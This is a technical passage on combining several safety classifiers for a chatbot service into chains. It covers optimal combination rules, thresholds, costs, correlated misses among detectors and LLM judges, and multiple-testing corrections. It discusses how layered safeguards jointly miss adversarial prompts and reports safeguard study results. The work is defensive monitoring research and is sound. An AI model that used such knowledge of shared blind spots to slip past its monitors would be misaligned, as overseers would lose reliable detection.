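When each of k detectors reports only whether it flags an item, x is a pattern of flags, and there are 2^k possible patterns. A combining rule specifies which patterns to block, so there are 16 possible rules for two detectors, 256 for three and about 4.3 billion for five.

Barreno, Cárdenas and Tygar (2007), in *Optimal ROC Curve for a Combination of Classifiers*, use the Neyman–Pearson lemma to avoid searching through every rule for combining the flags of k classifiers. They sort the patterns of flags by likelihood ratio. The first rule blocks only the pattern with the highest ratio, the second blocks the top two, and so on. This leaves at most 2^k + 1 rules, including the one that blocks nothing. Joining their points with straight lines gives the ROC curve, and no other combination of the flags has a point above it.

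For the three identical, independent detectors of the running example, the likelihood ratio depends only on the number of flags. Each flag multiplies it by 40, and each detector that does not flag multiplies it by 0.20/0.98, or about 0.204.

| Flags | Likelihood ratio | Harmful requests a day | Harmless requests a day |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 64,000 | 512 | 8 |
| 2 | 327 | 384 | 1,175 |
| 1 | 1.67 | 96 | 57,566 |
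| 0 | 0.0085 | 8 | 940,251 |

Blocking only the top row is the block-on-all rule, blocking the top two is the majority rule, and blocking the top three is block-on-any. All three rules are therefore optimal, each at its own false-block rate. Viswanathan and Varshney give the general result that when the detectors and their thresholds are identical, the best rule requires some minimum number of flags.

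Barreno and colleagues prove that block-on-any and block-on-all are always among the optimal rules if the detectors err independently and each is better than chance. A flag from such a detector raises the likelihood ratio, and a missing flag lowers it, so the pattern with every flag has the highest ratio and the pattern with none has the lowest. Block-on-all ("believe the negative" in medicine) therefore blocks the least of any rule on the curve that blocks anything, and block-on-any ("believe the positive") blocks the most of any that passes anything. With two detectors of unequal quality, the only rule between these two on the curve is to follow one detector and ignore the other.

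Neither result holds in general when the errors are related. Barreno and colleagues give this example with two detectors:

| First detector | Second detector | Share of harmful items | Share of harmless items | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| flag | no flag | 37.5% | 10% | 3.75 |
| flag | flag | 32.5% | 10% | 3.25 |
| no flag | no flag | 20% | 50% | 0.40 |
| no flag | flag | 10% | 30% | 0.33 |

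The strictest optimal rule blocks an item only if the first detector flags it and the second does not. It catches 37.5% of harmful items at a 10% false-block rate, while block-on-all catches 32.5% at the same rate. Block-on-any is also below the curve, because it catches 80% at a 50% false-block rate, while a random mixture of two better rules would catch 82% at that rate.

Taken alone, the second detector does slightly better than chance, flagging 42.5% of the harmful items and 40% of the harmless ones, but only because it tends to agree with the first. Among the items the first detector flags, the second flags 46% of the harmful ones and 50% of the harmless ones. Among the rest, it flags 33% of the harmful ones and 37.5% of the harmless ones. Once the operator knows the first detector's verdict, a flag from the second is weak evidence that the item is harmless.

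### Learning the order from data

To sort the patterns, an operator needs to know how often each one occurs among harmful and harmless items. Barreno and colleagues estimated these frequencies by running five classifiers on labelled data and counting the patterns. On test data from four public datasets, the combined curve lay above every individual classifier's curve. Their method took less than a minute for 20 classifiers, but the number of patterns doubles with each added classifier. They estimated that 40 classifiers would take almost a year and a half.

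The amount of labelled data may be a tighter limit than computing time. *Bayesian Classification and Feature Selection from Finite Data Sets* (Coetzee, Lawrence and Giles, 2000) shows how a small sample can put the patterns in the wrong order. In its example, the four patterns of two yes-or-no features have true likelihood ratios of 2.00, 1.40, 0.75 and 0.50. The estimates from 40 examples of each class were 3.00, 0.77, 0.78 and 0.42, so the second and third patterns changed places.

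An operator who trusted this sample and blocked the two patterns with the highest estimates would expect a recall of 62.5% at a false-block rate of 37.5%. The true recall would be 45%, at a false-block rate of 35%. Ranking the patterns correctly would allow a recall of 58% at that same 35% rate. Coetzee and colleagues found that the amount of data needed to measure a single fixed rule does not depend on the number of features. However, the amount needed to be sure of finding the best rule may grow exponentially with that number.

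This is an argument for simple rules when labelled attacks are scarce, but not all experiments support it. Khreich, Granger and colleagues (2010) report in *Boolean Combination of Classifiers in the ROC Space* that a wider search over combinations performed significantly better than block-on-any and block-on-all, especially when training data were limited and imbalanced. An operator can compare the two approaches on labelled items that were not used to choose the rule.

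### A weighted vote

If the detectors err independently, the operator does not have to count patterns at all. The likelihood ratio of a pattern is then the product of one factor per detector, so its logarithm is a sum. With aᵢ and bᵢ again for detector i's false-flag and miss rates, each detector contributes

ln[(1 − bᵢ)/aᵢ] if it flags the item, and ln[bᵢ/(1 − aᵢ)] if it does not.

The rule blocks the item if the total exceeds ln η. Chair and Varshney (1986) derived this weighted vote for networks of sensors such as radars in *Optimal Data Fusion in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems*. A detector with few false flags gets a large positive vote when it flags an item, and one with few misses gets a large negative vote when it doesn't flag one.

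Suppose one detector catches 90% of harmful items with 5% false flags, and two weaker ones each catch 60% with 10% false flags. The strong detector adds 2.89 to an item's total if it flags the item and subtracts 2.25 if it doesn't. Each weak detector adds 1.79 or subtracts 0.81. The total is 1.27 if only the strong detector flags the item and 1.33 if only the two weak ones do. Two weak flags therefore count for slightly more than one strong flag, but block-on-any and block-on-all treat the two cases the same.

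The vote requires each detector's error rates, which an operator may not know for live traffic. *Adaptive fusion by reinforcement learning for distributed detection systems* describes a way to estimate them without labels by comparing each detector's verdicts with the combined verdict of the others. This method would overrate detectors that make the same mistakes, because it would count their agreement as evidence of accuracy.

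Related errors also make the weighted vote suboptimal. In another example from Barreno and colleagues, one of the optimal rules blocks an item whenever the two detectors agree, even if they agree that it is harmless. No weighted vote with positive weights can produce this rule. *Optimal Data Fusion of Correlated Local Decisions in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems* (Kam, Zhu and Gray, 1992) adds terms to Chair and Varshney's formula to correct for correlations between detectors. When all the correlations are zero, the rule reduces to the original vote.

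### Choosing the thresholds and the rule together

Chair and Varshney took the detectors' thresholds as given and looked for the best way to combine the verdicts. Five years earlier, Tenney and Sandell had studied how to set the thresholds in *Detection with Distributed Sensors* (1981). For two detectors with independent observations, the best threshold for each depends on the other's, so an operator has to solve for both together.

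One of their examples, which Tsitsiklis repeats, shows where the link comes from. The loss is 0 if both detectors are right, 1 if one is wrong and some number greater than 2 if both are wrong. Because a joint mistake adds more loss than two separate ones, each detector should be set to guard against the other's likely errors.

Identical detectors can work best with different thresholds. Suppose a block-on-any chain has two copies of a detector that err independently, and each copy has two possible settings. The strict setting catches 50% of harmful requests and falsely flags no harmless ones, while the loose setting catches 90% and falsely flags 2%. If the limit on false flags for the whole chain is 2%, two strict copies catch 75% of harmful requests, and two loose copies exceed the limit at 3.96%. One strict and one loose copy catch 95% and reach exactly 2%. Viswanathan and Varshney report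 that identical thresholds lose little or nothing in many cases, and that with very many sensors, identical thresholds are as good as any others.

A full solution requires finding the best thresholds for every plausible combining rule and then comparing the rules. Under independence, the operator can skip any rule in which an extra flag could turn a block into a pass, but that still leaves 168 rules for four detectors and 7,581 for five.

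### What hard thresholds discard

Turning a detector's score into a flag discards the difference between a score just above the threshold and one far above it. The lemma lets us calculate how much recall this loses. In the example with the stronger and weaker detectors, let s be the stronger detector's score and w the weaker one's, both measured in standard deviations above the harmless mean. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio for the pair of scores is 3s + 2w − 6.5. The best possible rule therefore blocks when 3s + 2w exceeds a threshold, which is 8.39 for a false-block rate of 1%.

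The weighted sum misses 10.0% of harmful requests. Its mean is 13 higher for harmful requests than for harmless ones, and its standard deviation is √13, so the two groups are √13, or 3.61, standard deviations apart. The threshold for 1% false blocks is 2.33 standard deviations above the harmless mean, which leaves it 1.28 below the harmful one. The best separate thresholds miss 22.4% under block-on-any and 18.2% under block-on-all. Three requests show what makes the difference:

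| Stronger score | Weaker score | Likelihood ratio | Best block-on-any | Best block-on-all | Weighted sum |
|---:|---:|---:|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 1.7 | 10.0 | pass | pass | block |
| 2.5 | −0.5 | 1.0 | block | pass | pass |
| 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.6 | pass | block | pass |

The request in the first row is ten times as probable among harmful requests as among harmless ones, but both chains pass it because at least one score is too low to meet each rule. The other two requests are much weaker evidence of harm, but each chain blocks one of them.

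The weights do not have to be exact. An unweighted sum of the two scores, s + w, would miss 11.3%, so a plain average still achieves most of the gain. Anthropic averages two scores in one of its systems. However, the scores have to be on comparable scales, and raw outputs from two guard models usually are not. An operator would therefore first use labelled examples to convert each score into an estimated log-likelihood ratio. If the detectors err independently, adding these estimates gives the best rule.

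A chain can also recover part of the loss by passing a single flag from one stage to the next. The second stage then has two thresholds, a lower one for items that the first stage has flagged and a higher one for the rest. Viswanathan and Varshney prove that with two detectors, the best such arrangement is at least as good as the best rule for combining two separate verdicts. In the example, the weaker detector could go first and flag 11.5% of harmless requests. The stronger detector would then use a threshold of 1.56 for flagged requests and 2.68 for the others. This chain misses 13.9% of harmful requests at the same 1% false-block rate. With the stronger detector first, the lowest miss rate is about 17.1%, though Viswanathan and Varshney note that putting the better detector last is not always best.

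### Why chains still use hard thresholds

Computing a weighted sum requires running both detectors on every request. In the example's best block-on-all chain, if the weaker detector goes first, the stronger one checks only about a third of the traffic, because the weaker one flags 34.5% of harmless requests. If the stronger detector is a large language model, this reduction in computation may be worth the additional misses.

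An operator can get a similar saving without discarding the first score. In Le and Jones's cascade, each early stage either allows an item or sends it on, and every later stage uses the evidence from all stages so far. Le and Jones prove that, under mild conditions, letting early stages block items too would not improve the result.

In the two-detector example, the chain could pass every request that the weaker detector scores below the mean for harmless requests, and apply the weighted sum to the rest. The stronger detector would then run on only half of the harmless requests, and the chain would miss at most another 2.3% of the harmful ones.

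Deciding in stages also reduces delay. A service that displays an answer as the model writes it cannot wait for a score on the finished text, and a prompt classifier can block a request before the model has written anything. Hard thresholds also make a chain less fragile when a detector fails to respond. A block-on-any chain can continue with the other detectors at their existing thresholds, whereas a weighted sum is missing a term and needs a new cut-off.

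Many stages also enforce separate policies. A moderate score from a detector for sexual content and another from a detector for malicious code do not add up to strong evidence of either. With separate thresholds, the operator can tell a user which rule the request broke, and can be stricter about some kinds of harm than others. Feng and colleagues prove that a decision-maker whose cut-off varies from case to case falls below the best overall ROC curve. This is not a defect in a chain with a stricter cut-off for weapons than for insults, because the curve counts all misses equally and the cut-offs differ because some misses do more harm.

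### Choosing the operating point by cost

The ROC curve shows which combinations of errors are possible, and the costs of the errors determine which combination is best. Let π again be the base rate. An item with likelihood ratio L has odds of Lπ to 1 − π of being harmful. Blocking it is the cheaper choice when the expected cost of a miss is greater than the expected cost of a false block, which is when

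L > (cost of a false block × share of items that are harmless) / (cost of a miss × share of items that are harmful).

The right-hand side is the η of the Neyman-Pearson lemma and the slope of the ROC curve at the best operating point. Provost and Fawcett draw a line with this slope and move it towards the upper left until it just touches the convex hull. In their example, harmless cases outnumber harmful ones by 5 to 1. If the two errors are equally bad, the slope is 5. If a miss is 25 times as bad as a false alarm, the slope is 1/5, and the best operating point has higher recall and more false alarms.

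For the three identical detectors with a base rate of 0.1%, the cut-off is 999 divided by the number of false blocks that would be as bad as one miss. The table gives each rule's total loss per day, measured in false blocks.

| Cost of one miss | Cut-off | Block-on-all | Majority | Block-on-any |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 999 | **496** | 1,287 | 58,757 |
| 100 | 9.99 | 48,808 | **11,583** | 59,549 |
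| 1,000 | 0.999 | 488,008 | 105,183 | **66,749** |

If a miss is as bad as 100 false blocks, for example, the rule should block requests with two flags, whose ratio is 327, and pass those with one flag, whose ratio is 1.67. The majority rule does this, and it has the lowest average loss of the three rules. Mixing rules at random would not reduce the loss further, since a mixture's average loss cannot be lower than that of the best rule in it.

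Few operators could say whether a miss is as bad as 50 false blocks or 500, but they often don't need to know. The majority rule remains the best choice as long as a miss is between about 3 and 600 times as bad as a false block. Provost and Fawcett recommend checking this by converting the plausible range for this ratio into a range of slopes and seeing whether the same point on the hull is best throughout.

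The base rate affects the cut-off as much as the relative weight of misses and false blocks does. If a miss counts as much as 100 false blocks, an attack that raised the harmful share of traffic from 0.1% to 1% would lower the cut-off from 9.99 to 0.99. Requests with a single flag would then be worth blocking, so block-on-any would become the best rule.

A false-block budget implies how much worse a miss is than a false block, even if the operator never states it. In the weighted-sum example, a budget of 1% corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 6.6 at the cut-off. With a base rate of 0.1%, this is the best operating point only if a miss is about 150 times as bad as a false block (999/6.6). An operator who considers a miss much worse than that should allow more than 1% false blocks.

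## Detectors that fail on the same requests

If two detectors tend to miss the same harmful requests, combining them catches fewer extra requests than the product formulas predict, so thresholds chosen with those formulas may be wrong.

### Adding a covariance to the product

Among harmful requests, let M₁ equal 1 when one detector misses a request and 0 when it catches it, and let M₂ do the same for another detector. The averages of M₁ and M₂ are the miss rates b₁ and b₂. The average of M₁ × M₂ is the share of harmful requests that both detectors miss, because the product is 1 only when both miss. The covariance c is, by definition, this average minus b₁ × b₂, so

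P(both miss) = b₁b₂ + c.

Dividing c by √[b₁(1 − b₁)b₂(1 − b₂)] gives the correlation φ, which is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if the two detectors miss exactly the same requests. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) uses this form of the formula to analyze safeguards around a chatbot.

Two detectors from the running example each miss 20% of harmful requests. For them the square root is 0.16, so together they miss 4% + 16% × φ. At a correlation of 0.3, they miss 88 of the day's 1,000 harmful requests, compared with 40 if their errors were independent. The second detector still catches 112 of the 200 requests that the first one misses, but independent errors would raise that to 160. The misses of the two language-model judges that Yang tested had a correlation of about 0.44.

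Harmless requests have their own covariance, which can be larger or smaller than the one for harmful requests. Vacek (1985) and other medical statisticians correct for both when they combine diagnostic tests. *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test* gives the formulas, with separate covariances for people with and without the disease. For moderate dependence, its simulations set each covariance halfway between zero and its largest possible value. The table uses the same settings for two detectors that each miss 20% of harmful requests and flag 2% of harmless ones.

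| | Independent errors | Halfway | Complete overlap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Block-on-any: miss rate | 4% | 12% | 20% |
| Block-on-any: false-block rate | 3.96% | 2.98% | 2% |
| Block-on-all: miss rate | 36% | 28% | 20% |
| Block-on-all: false-block rate | 0.04% | 1.02% | 2% |

### Limits that hold under any dependence

An operator who knows only each detector's own error rates can still put limits on the chain's. Two detectors cannot jointly miss more requests than the better one misses alone, and their misses must overlap if the two miss rates add up to more than 100%. Therefore

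max(0, b₁ + b₂ − 1) ≤ P(both miss) ≤ min(b₁, b₂).

Under block-on-any, the false-block rate A is a₁ + a₂ minus the share of harmless requests that both detectors flag, so

max(a₁, a₂) ≤ A ≤ min(1, a₁ + a₂).

Two detectors with 2% false-block rates give a chain with a false-block rate between 2% and 4%. The product rule, which assumes independent errors, gives 3.96%, so it can understate the true rate by at most 0.04 percentage points. Two detectors with 20% miss rates can both miss anything from 0% to 20% of harmful requests. The product rule gives 4%, but the true rate could be five times as high. With three such detectors, the product rule gives 0.8%, and the true rate could be 25 times as high.

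Under block-on-any, the product rule thus estimates false blocks fairly well but estimates misses poorly, because a single detector can cause a false block, while a miss requires all of them to err on the same request. Block-on-all reverses this. The miss rate of two detectors must then be between 20% and 40%, and the product rule's 36% is near the top of that range. Their false-block rate could be as high as 2%, 50 times the product rule's 0.04%.

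The best detector to add also depends on the rule. Fanshawe and colleagues explain that, for medical tests, negative correlation between results among diseased patients and positive correlation among healthy ones both improve a block-on-any combination. Both make a block-on-all combination worse.

### Why separately built detectors share misses

Detectors can share errors even if their developers never communicate, because some requests are harder to classify than others. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) modeled this in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* for N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system uses the majority output. Their model can also be applied to the set of all detectors that developers might build for a task. The difficulty of a harmful request x, written d(x), is then the share of these detectors that would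 miss it.

The average of d over all harmful requests is the miss rate of a typical detector. For any one request, two detectors picked at random both miss with probability d(x)². Averaging over the requests gives

P(both miss) = average of d² = (average of d)² + variance of d.

The covariance in the earlier formula is therefore the variance of difficulty. A variance cannot be negative, so detectors picked this way do no better on average than the product rule predicts. Eckhardt and Lee prove that they match this prediction only if all requests that can occur are equally difficult.

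Suppose 90% of harmful requests are easy and 10% are hard, and a typical detector misses 5% of the easy ones and 95% of the hard ones. One detector misses 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 14% of harmful requests. Two detectors both miss 0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.95² = 9.25%.

| Detectors under block-on-any | Actual miss rate | Product rule |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 14% | 14% |
| 2 | 9.25% | 1.96% |
| 3 | 8.6% | 0.27% |
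| 10 | 6.0% | less than 0.000001% |

Two detectors together let through about 92 of every 1,000 harmful requests, and 90 of those are hard, so a third detector has almost no easy ones left to catch. A majority vote does worse because most detectors miss nearly every hard request. With three detectors, it misses 10.6% of harmful requests, and adding more detectors never brings that below 10%.

This example is close to the worst case. According to *Understanding the effects of conditional dependence in research studies* (2016), covariance is largest when a hidden factor has only two levels and affects both tests very strongly. If difficulty varied more gradually, two detectors with the same average miss rate would share fewer misses.

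Different kinds of detector may also find different requests hard. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extends the model of Eckhardt and Lee to programs that teams develop by different methods, and shows that using different methods makes joint failures less likely. In the example, suppose a second kind of detector also finds a tenth of requests hard, but only half of those are hard for the first kind. Each detector still misses 14% alone, but a pair with one of each kind misses 5.2% instead of 9.25%. If no request is hard for both kinds, the pair misses only 1.15%, less than the product rule's 1.96%.

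### Twenty-seven programs for one task

The best-known test of independence comes from software engineering. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) had 27 students at two universities each write a program from the same specification. The program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the project with each other, and each program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests. They then ran all the programs on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a program they had good reason to trust.

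Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. If the programs had failed independently at their observed rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 tests. This happened on 1,255 tests, including two on which eight programs failed. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% level, with a test statistic of 100.51 against a threshold of 2.33.

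Some pairs of programs had completely overlapping failures. One program from the University of Virginia failed on 323 tests, and one from the University of California, Irvine failed on all of them. If their failures had been independent, the expected overlap would have been 0.3 tests. The causes that Knight and Leveson describe fit the idea that some parts of a problem are harder than others. For instance, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers.

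Proponents of N-version programming criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson complained in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had described it inaccurately. They had cautioned in the original paper that the result might not extend to other applications and did not mean that redundant programs were useless. The experiment shows that separate development does not guarantee independent errors, but it cannot show how much the errors of two safety classifiers will overlap.

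### Shared errors among language models

Many guard models start out as general language models, so errors shared among general models are relevant to them. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard and 71 models on 14,042 questions from another. When two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time in the group of 349 and 60% of the time in the group of 71. If models had chosen among the wrong answers at random, the rates would have been 13% and 33%.

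Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture agreed more often on wrong answers, but so did more accurate models in general. A Google model and one from the company Writer were both wrong on about 22% of the questions and gave the same wrong answer on nearly all of them. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

This measure is the rate at which two models give the same answer when both are wrong. It doesn't show how often both are wrong, so it does not translate directly into a miss rate for a chain. For detectors with only two verdicts, it would always be 100%, because two detectors that both err on a harmful request have both passed it.

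Studies of language models as judges, which grade the outputs of other models, come closer. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, or 51 in total, whereas independence would predict fewer than one such item. The title refers to a standard conversion,

effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1) × average correlation],

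which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. An average of the nine votes is about as reliable as an average of 2.18 independent ones.

Choosing models from different families reduces their shared errors but does not eliminate them. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shops, errors correlated at 0.53 between models of the same family and 0.34 between models of different families, and 21 judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent votes, and that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate their shared errors.

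An operator should not use the effective number to calculate the miss rate of a block-on-any chain, because the result can be too low. In the example with easy and hard requests, the correlation is 0.605, so the effective number for ten detectors is 1.55. Raising each detector's 14% miss rate to the power of 1.55 gives 4.7%, but the chain's actual miss rate is 6.0%.

Overlapping failures can also make a majority vote less accurate than the best single detector while leaving block-on-any useful. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. Their majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, and the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. If the models were detectors and the questions were harmful requests, block-on-any would miss only 1.6% of them, but it would also make every false block that any of the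 15 made.

### Shared errors among safeguards

Alotaibi and Ahmed measured overlap among seven safeguards for Vicuna-7B, a small open chatbot from 2023. Five of the seven can block a prompt: a guard model with 8 billion parameters, two probes, a filter for improbable text, and a check for unusual tokens. The other two change how the chatbot generates its answer. Alotaibi and Ahmed set the thresholds of the probes, the filter, and the token check so that each blocked 1% of ordinary instructions.

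They ran all seven on the same 800 adversarial prompts. The guard model blocked 786 of them, while the other four blocking safeguards blocked 30, 7, 0 and 0. The last two had a correlation of 1 with each other, but only because neither blocked anything at its current threshold. The chatbot gave harmful answers to 73.5% of the prompts with the filter alone, the same as with no safeguard, and to 71.1% with the better of the two probes alone. Using the filter and that probe together would still give a rate of 71.1%, not the 52% found by multiplying the two rates, because the filter adds nothing.

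A correlation between two detectors can therefore reflect their thresholds as much as how they work, and it can also reflect the test itself. In another experiment, Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked each safeguard separately and recorded which of 100 harmful tasks succeeded. The average correlation between safeguards, excluding the guard model, was 0.585. But two attacks on the chatbot without any safeguard had a correlation of 0.620, so the 0.585 is not evidence that the safeguards share particular weaknesses.

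Differences in task difficulty accounted for much of the association, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. When Alotaibi and Ahmed adjusted for how often each task succeeded against the undefended chatbot, the average correlation fell by 71%. On Llama-2-7b-chat, which refuses harmful requests more readily, it fell by only 34%. These correlations should not be used in the covariance formula, which requires both detectors to judge the same input, because each safeguard was tested on different prompts.

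When Alotaibi and Ahmed tested the seven safeguards one at a time on 100 harmless prompts resembling harmful ones, 60% of the prompts were refused by at least one safeguard. Independent refusals at the same rates would have given 81%, so the errors overlapped, which helps a block-on-any chain. But the working chain they built from the safeguards refused 83%, including 23 prompts that no safeguard had refused alone. They attribute this to the two safeguards that alter the chatbot's generation. These two break the covariance formula's assumption that adding a stage does not change what the other stages receive.

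These results come from one set of safeguards and two old chatbots, so the numbers may not apply to current systems. Other combinations of detectors may share fewer failures. For instance, Cunningham and colleagues report that probes and separate text classifiers seem to pick up complementary signals.

### Setting thresholds when misses overlap

Overlap changes how an operator should divide a false-block budget. In the example with a stronger and a weaker detector and a 1% budget, the stronger detector misses 250 of 1,000 harmful requests if it gets the whole budget. If the detectors err independently, the best division raises that to 276, and the weaker detector catches about 50 of the 276. If it catches fewer than 26, the chain misses more than the stronger detector would alone. This happens when the correlation between their misses is above about 0.15, which is well below the averages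 for the panels of judges. If the two detectors also flag the same harmless requests, the chain uses less than its budget, but by at most 0.19 percentage points.

To find a better division, the operator needs the joint miss rate at every pair of thresholds, not only the present one. One way to estimate it is with a copula, a function that links two separate distributions into a joint one. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling*, applied copulas to cascades in which a small language model answers a question if it is confident enough and otherwise passes it to a larger one. They used the Gumbel copula,

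C(u, v) = exp(−[(−ln u)^θ + (−ln v)^θ]^(1/θ)), with θ = 1/(1 − K).

K is Kendall's rank correlation, the probability that two detectors rank a random pair of items in the same order minus the probability that they rank it in opposite orders. If u and v are the miss rates b₁ and b₂, the shares of harmful requests that score below each detector's threshold, then C(u, v) is the joint miss rate. The operator would fit another copula to the harmless requests.

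With K = 0.5, θ is 2, and the formula gives these results:

| Each detector misses | Both miss, Gumbel copula | Both miss, independent errors |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 40% | 27.4% | 16% |
| 20% | 10.3% | 4% |
| 1% | 0.15% | 0.01% |

For longer cascades, Zellinger and Thomson assumed that each model's confidence depends on earlier models only through the one immediately before it. A cascade of k models then needs only k − 1 numbers to describe the dependence. They fitted the method on about 300 examples from each of six benchmarks and tested it on all 26 cascades that can be built from five Llama models.

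With three or more models, the method reduced the area under the error-cost curve by 4.3% on average compared with a general-purpose optimizer, and by 2.0% compared with a fine grid search. With 30 or fewer examples, the reductions were 10.2% and 5.6%. For cascades of two models, the method was about as good as the alternatives. The advantage with few examples would be valuable for safety classifiers, since labelled attacks are often scarce, but the benchmarks covered question answering, mathematics and summarization, not the detection of harmful requests.

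The Gumbel copula could also underestimate how often detectors miss the same harmful requests. In the table, when each detector misses 20% of harmful requests, the second misses about half of what the first misses. When each misses 1%, the second misses only 15% of what the first misses, and this share keeps falling toward zero as the miss rates fall. If nearly every detector misses a particular group of requests, the share would not fall toward zero. An operator should therefore compare the copula's predictions with counts of requests that both detectors miss, especially at low thresholds.

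### How to measure overlap

An operator can measure joint errors directly by running every stage on the same labelled items and counting the errors separately for harmful and harmless items. Each stage has to score every item, including those that an earlier stage would normally have blocked or passed. If the operator keeps the scores as well as the verdicts, they can use the same data to count joint errors at any other set of thresholds.

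These counts can change which detector an operator should add. Suppose the present detector misses 200 of 1,000 harmful test requests. Candidate A also misses 200, including 90 that the present detector misses. Candidate B misses 300, including only 60 that the present detector misses. A block-on-any chain would therefore miss 9% of the harmful requests with A and 6% with B. If the two candidates' false blocks are similar, B is the better addition, even though it misses more requests on its own.

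With three or more stages, the operator should count the requests that all of them miss, because this number can't be calculated from results for pairs. In the example with easy and hard requests, one detector misses 14% of harmful requests, and two both miss 9.25%. Those figures would be the same if a harder group made up 21.2% of harmful requests and a typical detector missed 66.1% of that group and nothing else. But ten detectors would then all miss only 0.3% of harmful requests, compared with 6.0% in the original example.

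The labels should not come from a language model that may share the detectors' errors. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models. This overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the grader, because the grader marked wrong answers as correct when it had made the same mistake. A labelling model could likewise hide joint misses by labelling harmful requests as harmless when the detectors also miss them.

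Very low joint miss rates are hard to confirm by testing. Five independent detectors with 20% miss rates would jointly miss about one harmful request in 3,000, so a test set of 1,000 harmful requests would probably contain no joint miss. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no feasible experiment can justify assuming independence for software that must almost never fail. Even a large test set may understate how often the detectors miss the same requests in use, because adversaries look for requests that every detector misses.

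## Theory: familywise error and false discovery control

A chain tests each request several times, a conversation contains many requests, and a large service handles millions of conversations. Each test is another chance for a false alarm. Statistical methods for limiting false alarms across many tests control one of two rates. The familywise error rate is the probability of at least one false alarm in a set of tests. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false alarms among all alarms raised.

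### From scores to p-values

To use these methods, an operator treats each detector as a test of the hypothesis that a request is harmless. The test gives a p-value, which is the probability that a harmless request would score at least as high as this one did. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, estimate p-values from a calibration set, which in this case is a collection of n harmless requests that the operator has kept aside:

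p = (1 + number of calibration requests that score at least as high) / (n + 1).

Suppose the calibration set has 1,999 harmless requests, and seven of them score at least as high as a new request. The new request's p-value is 8/2,000, or 0.004. If the new request is also harmless and comes from the same kind of traffic, its score is equally likely to take any rank among the 2,000. A harmless request therefore has a 0.4% chance of getting a p-value of 0.004 or less, so a detector that flags requests with p-values in that range has a false-block rate of 0.4%. This rate is an average over possible calibration sets, and any one set can give a somewhat higher or lower rate.

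Converting scores to p-values puts different detectors on one scale, even if their raw scores are badly calibrated, and requires no examples of harmful requests. It doesn't improve any individual detector, because flagging low p-values is the same as flagging high scores.

If 0.1% of requests are harmful and half of those get a p-value of 0.004 or lower, about 89% of all requests with p-values this low are harmless. A p-value of 0.004 therefore does not mean that the request has a 0.4% chance of being harmless.

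### Bonferroni, Šidák and Holm

Any flag on a harmless request is a false alarm. Under the block-on-any rule, one flag blocks the request, so the chain's false-block rate is the familywise error rate of the tests on one request. Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues (2022) use this equivalence in *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* to combine several scores that indicate whether an input is unlike a model's training data.

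Let α be the false-block budget and k the number of detectors. The Bonferroni and Šidák corrections both divide the budget equally, so each detector flags a request if its p-value is at or below α/k (Bonferroni) or 1 − (1 − α)^(1/k) (Šidák). Bonferroni keeps the false-block rate within the budget however the detectors' errors are related, while Šidák uses exactly the whole budget if false flags are independent. With four detectors and a 1% budget, the limits are 0.25% and 0.251%. Šidák's worst case is a false-block rate of 1.004%, which occurs when false flags never coincide.

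Small limits require large calibration sets. With n calibration requests, the lowest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a detector with a limit of 0.25% cannot flag anything unless it has at least 399 calibration requests. With a total budget of 0.1%, the detector's limit would fall to 0.025%, and it would need at least 3,999.

Holm's method, published in 1979, sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. It compares the smallest with α/k, the next with α/(k − 1), the next with α/(k − 2), and so on. It flags each detector's result until it reaches a p-value above its limit, then stops without flagging that result or any after it. It flags everything that Bonferroni does and sometimes more, with the same familywise guarantee.

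Replacing Bonferroni with Holm never changes whether a chain blocks a request. The chain blocks a request if at least one classifier flags it, and Holm's method allows a flag only if the smallest p-value is at most α/k, which is also Bonferroni's condition. Holm's looser limits apply only after the request is already blocked.

Holm's method can still help a service tell a user which policies a request broke. Each detector then needs its own hypothesis, such as "this request does not ask for malicious code", and its own calibration set. Harmless requests alone may not show how often the code detector would mistakenly flag a harmful request that asks for no malicious code, such as one for bomb-making instructions.

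### Benjamini-Hochberg and the Simes test

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure (1995) also sorts the p-values, but it compares the i-th smallest with a limit of iα/k. It finds the largest i for which the p-value is within its limit, then flags that result and all those with smaller p-values, including any that exceed their own limits.

A chain that applies this procedure to the detectors' p-values for one request blocks the request when at least one of the sorted p-values is within its limit. This is the Simes test of the hypothesis that the request is harmless. It can block a request when several detectors give moderately small p-values, even if none of them meets the Bonferroni limit.

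The table applies these methods to a request with four p-values. The budget is 1%, and each detector has 1,999 calibration requests.

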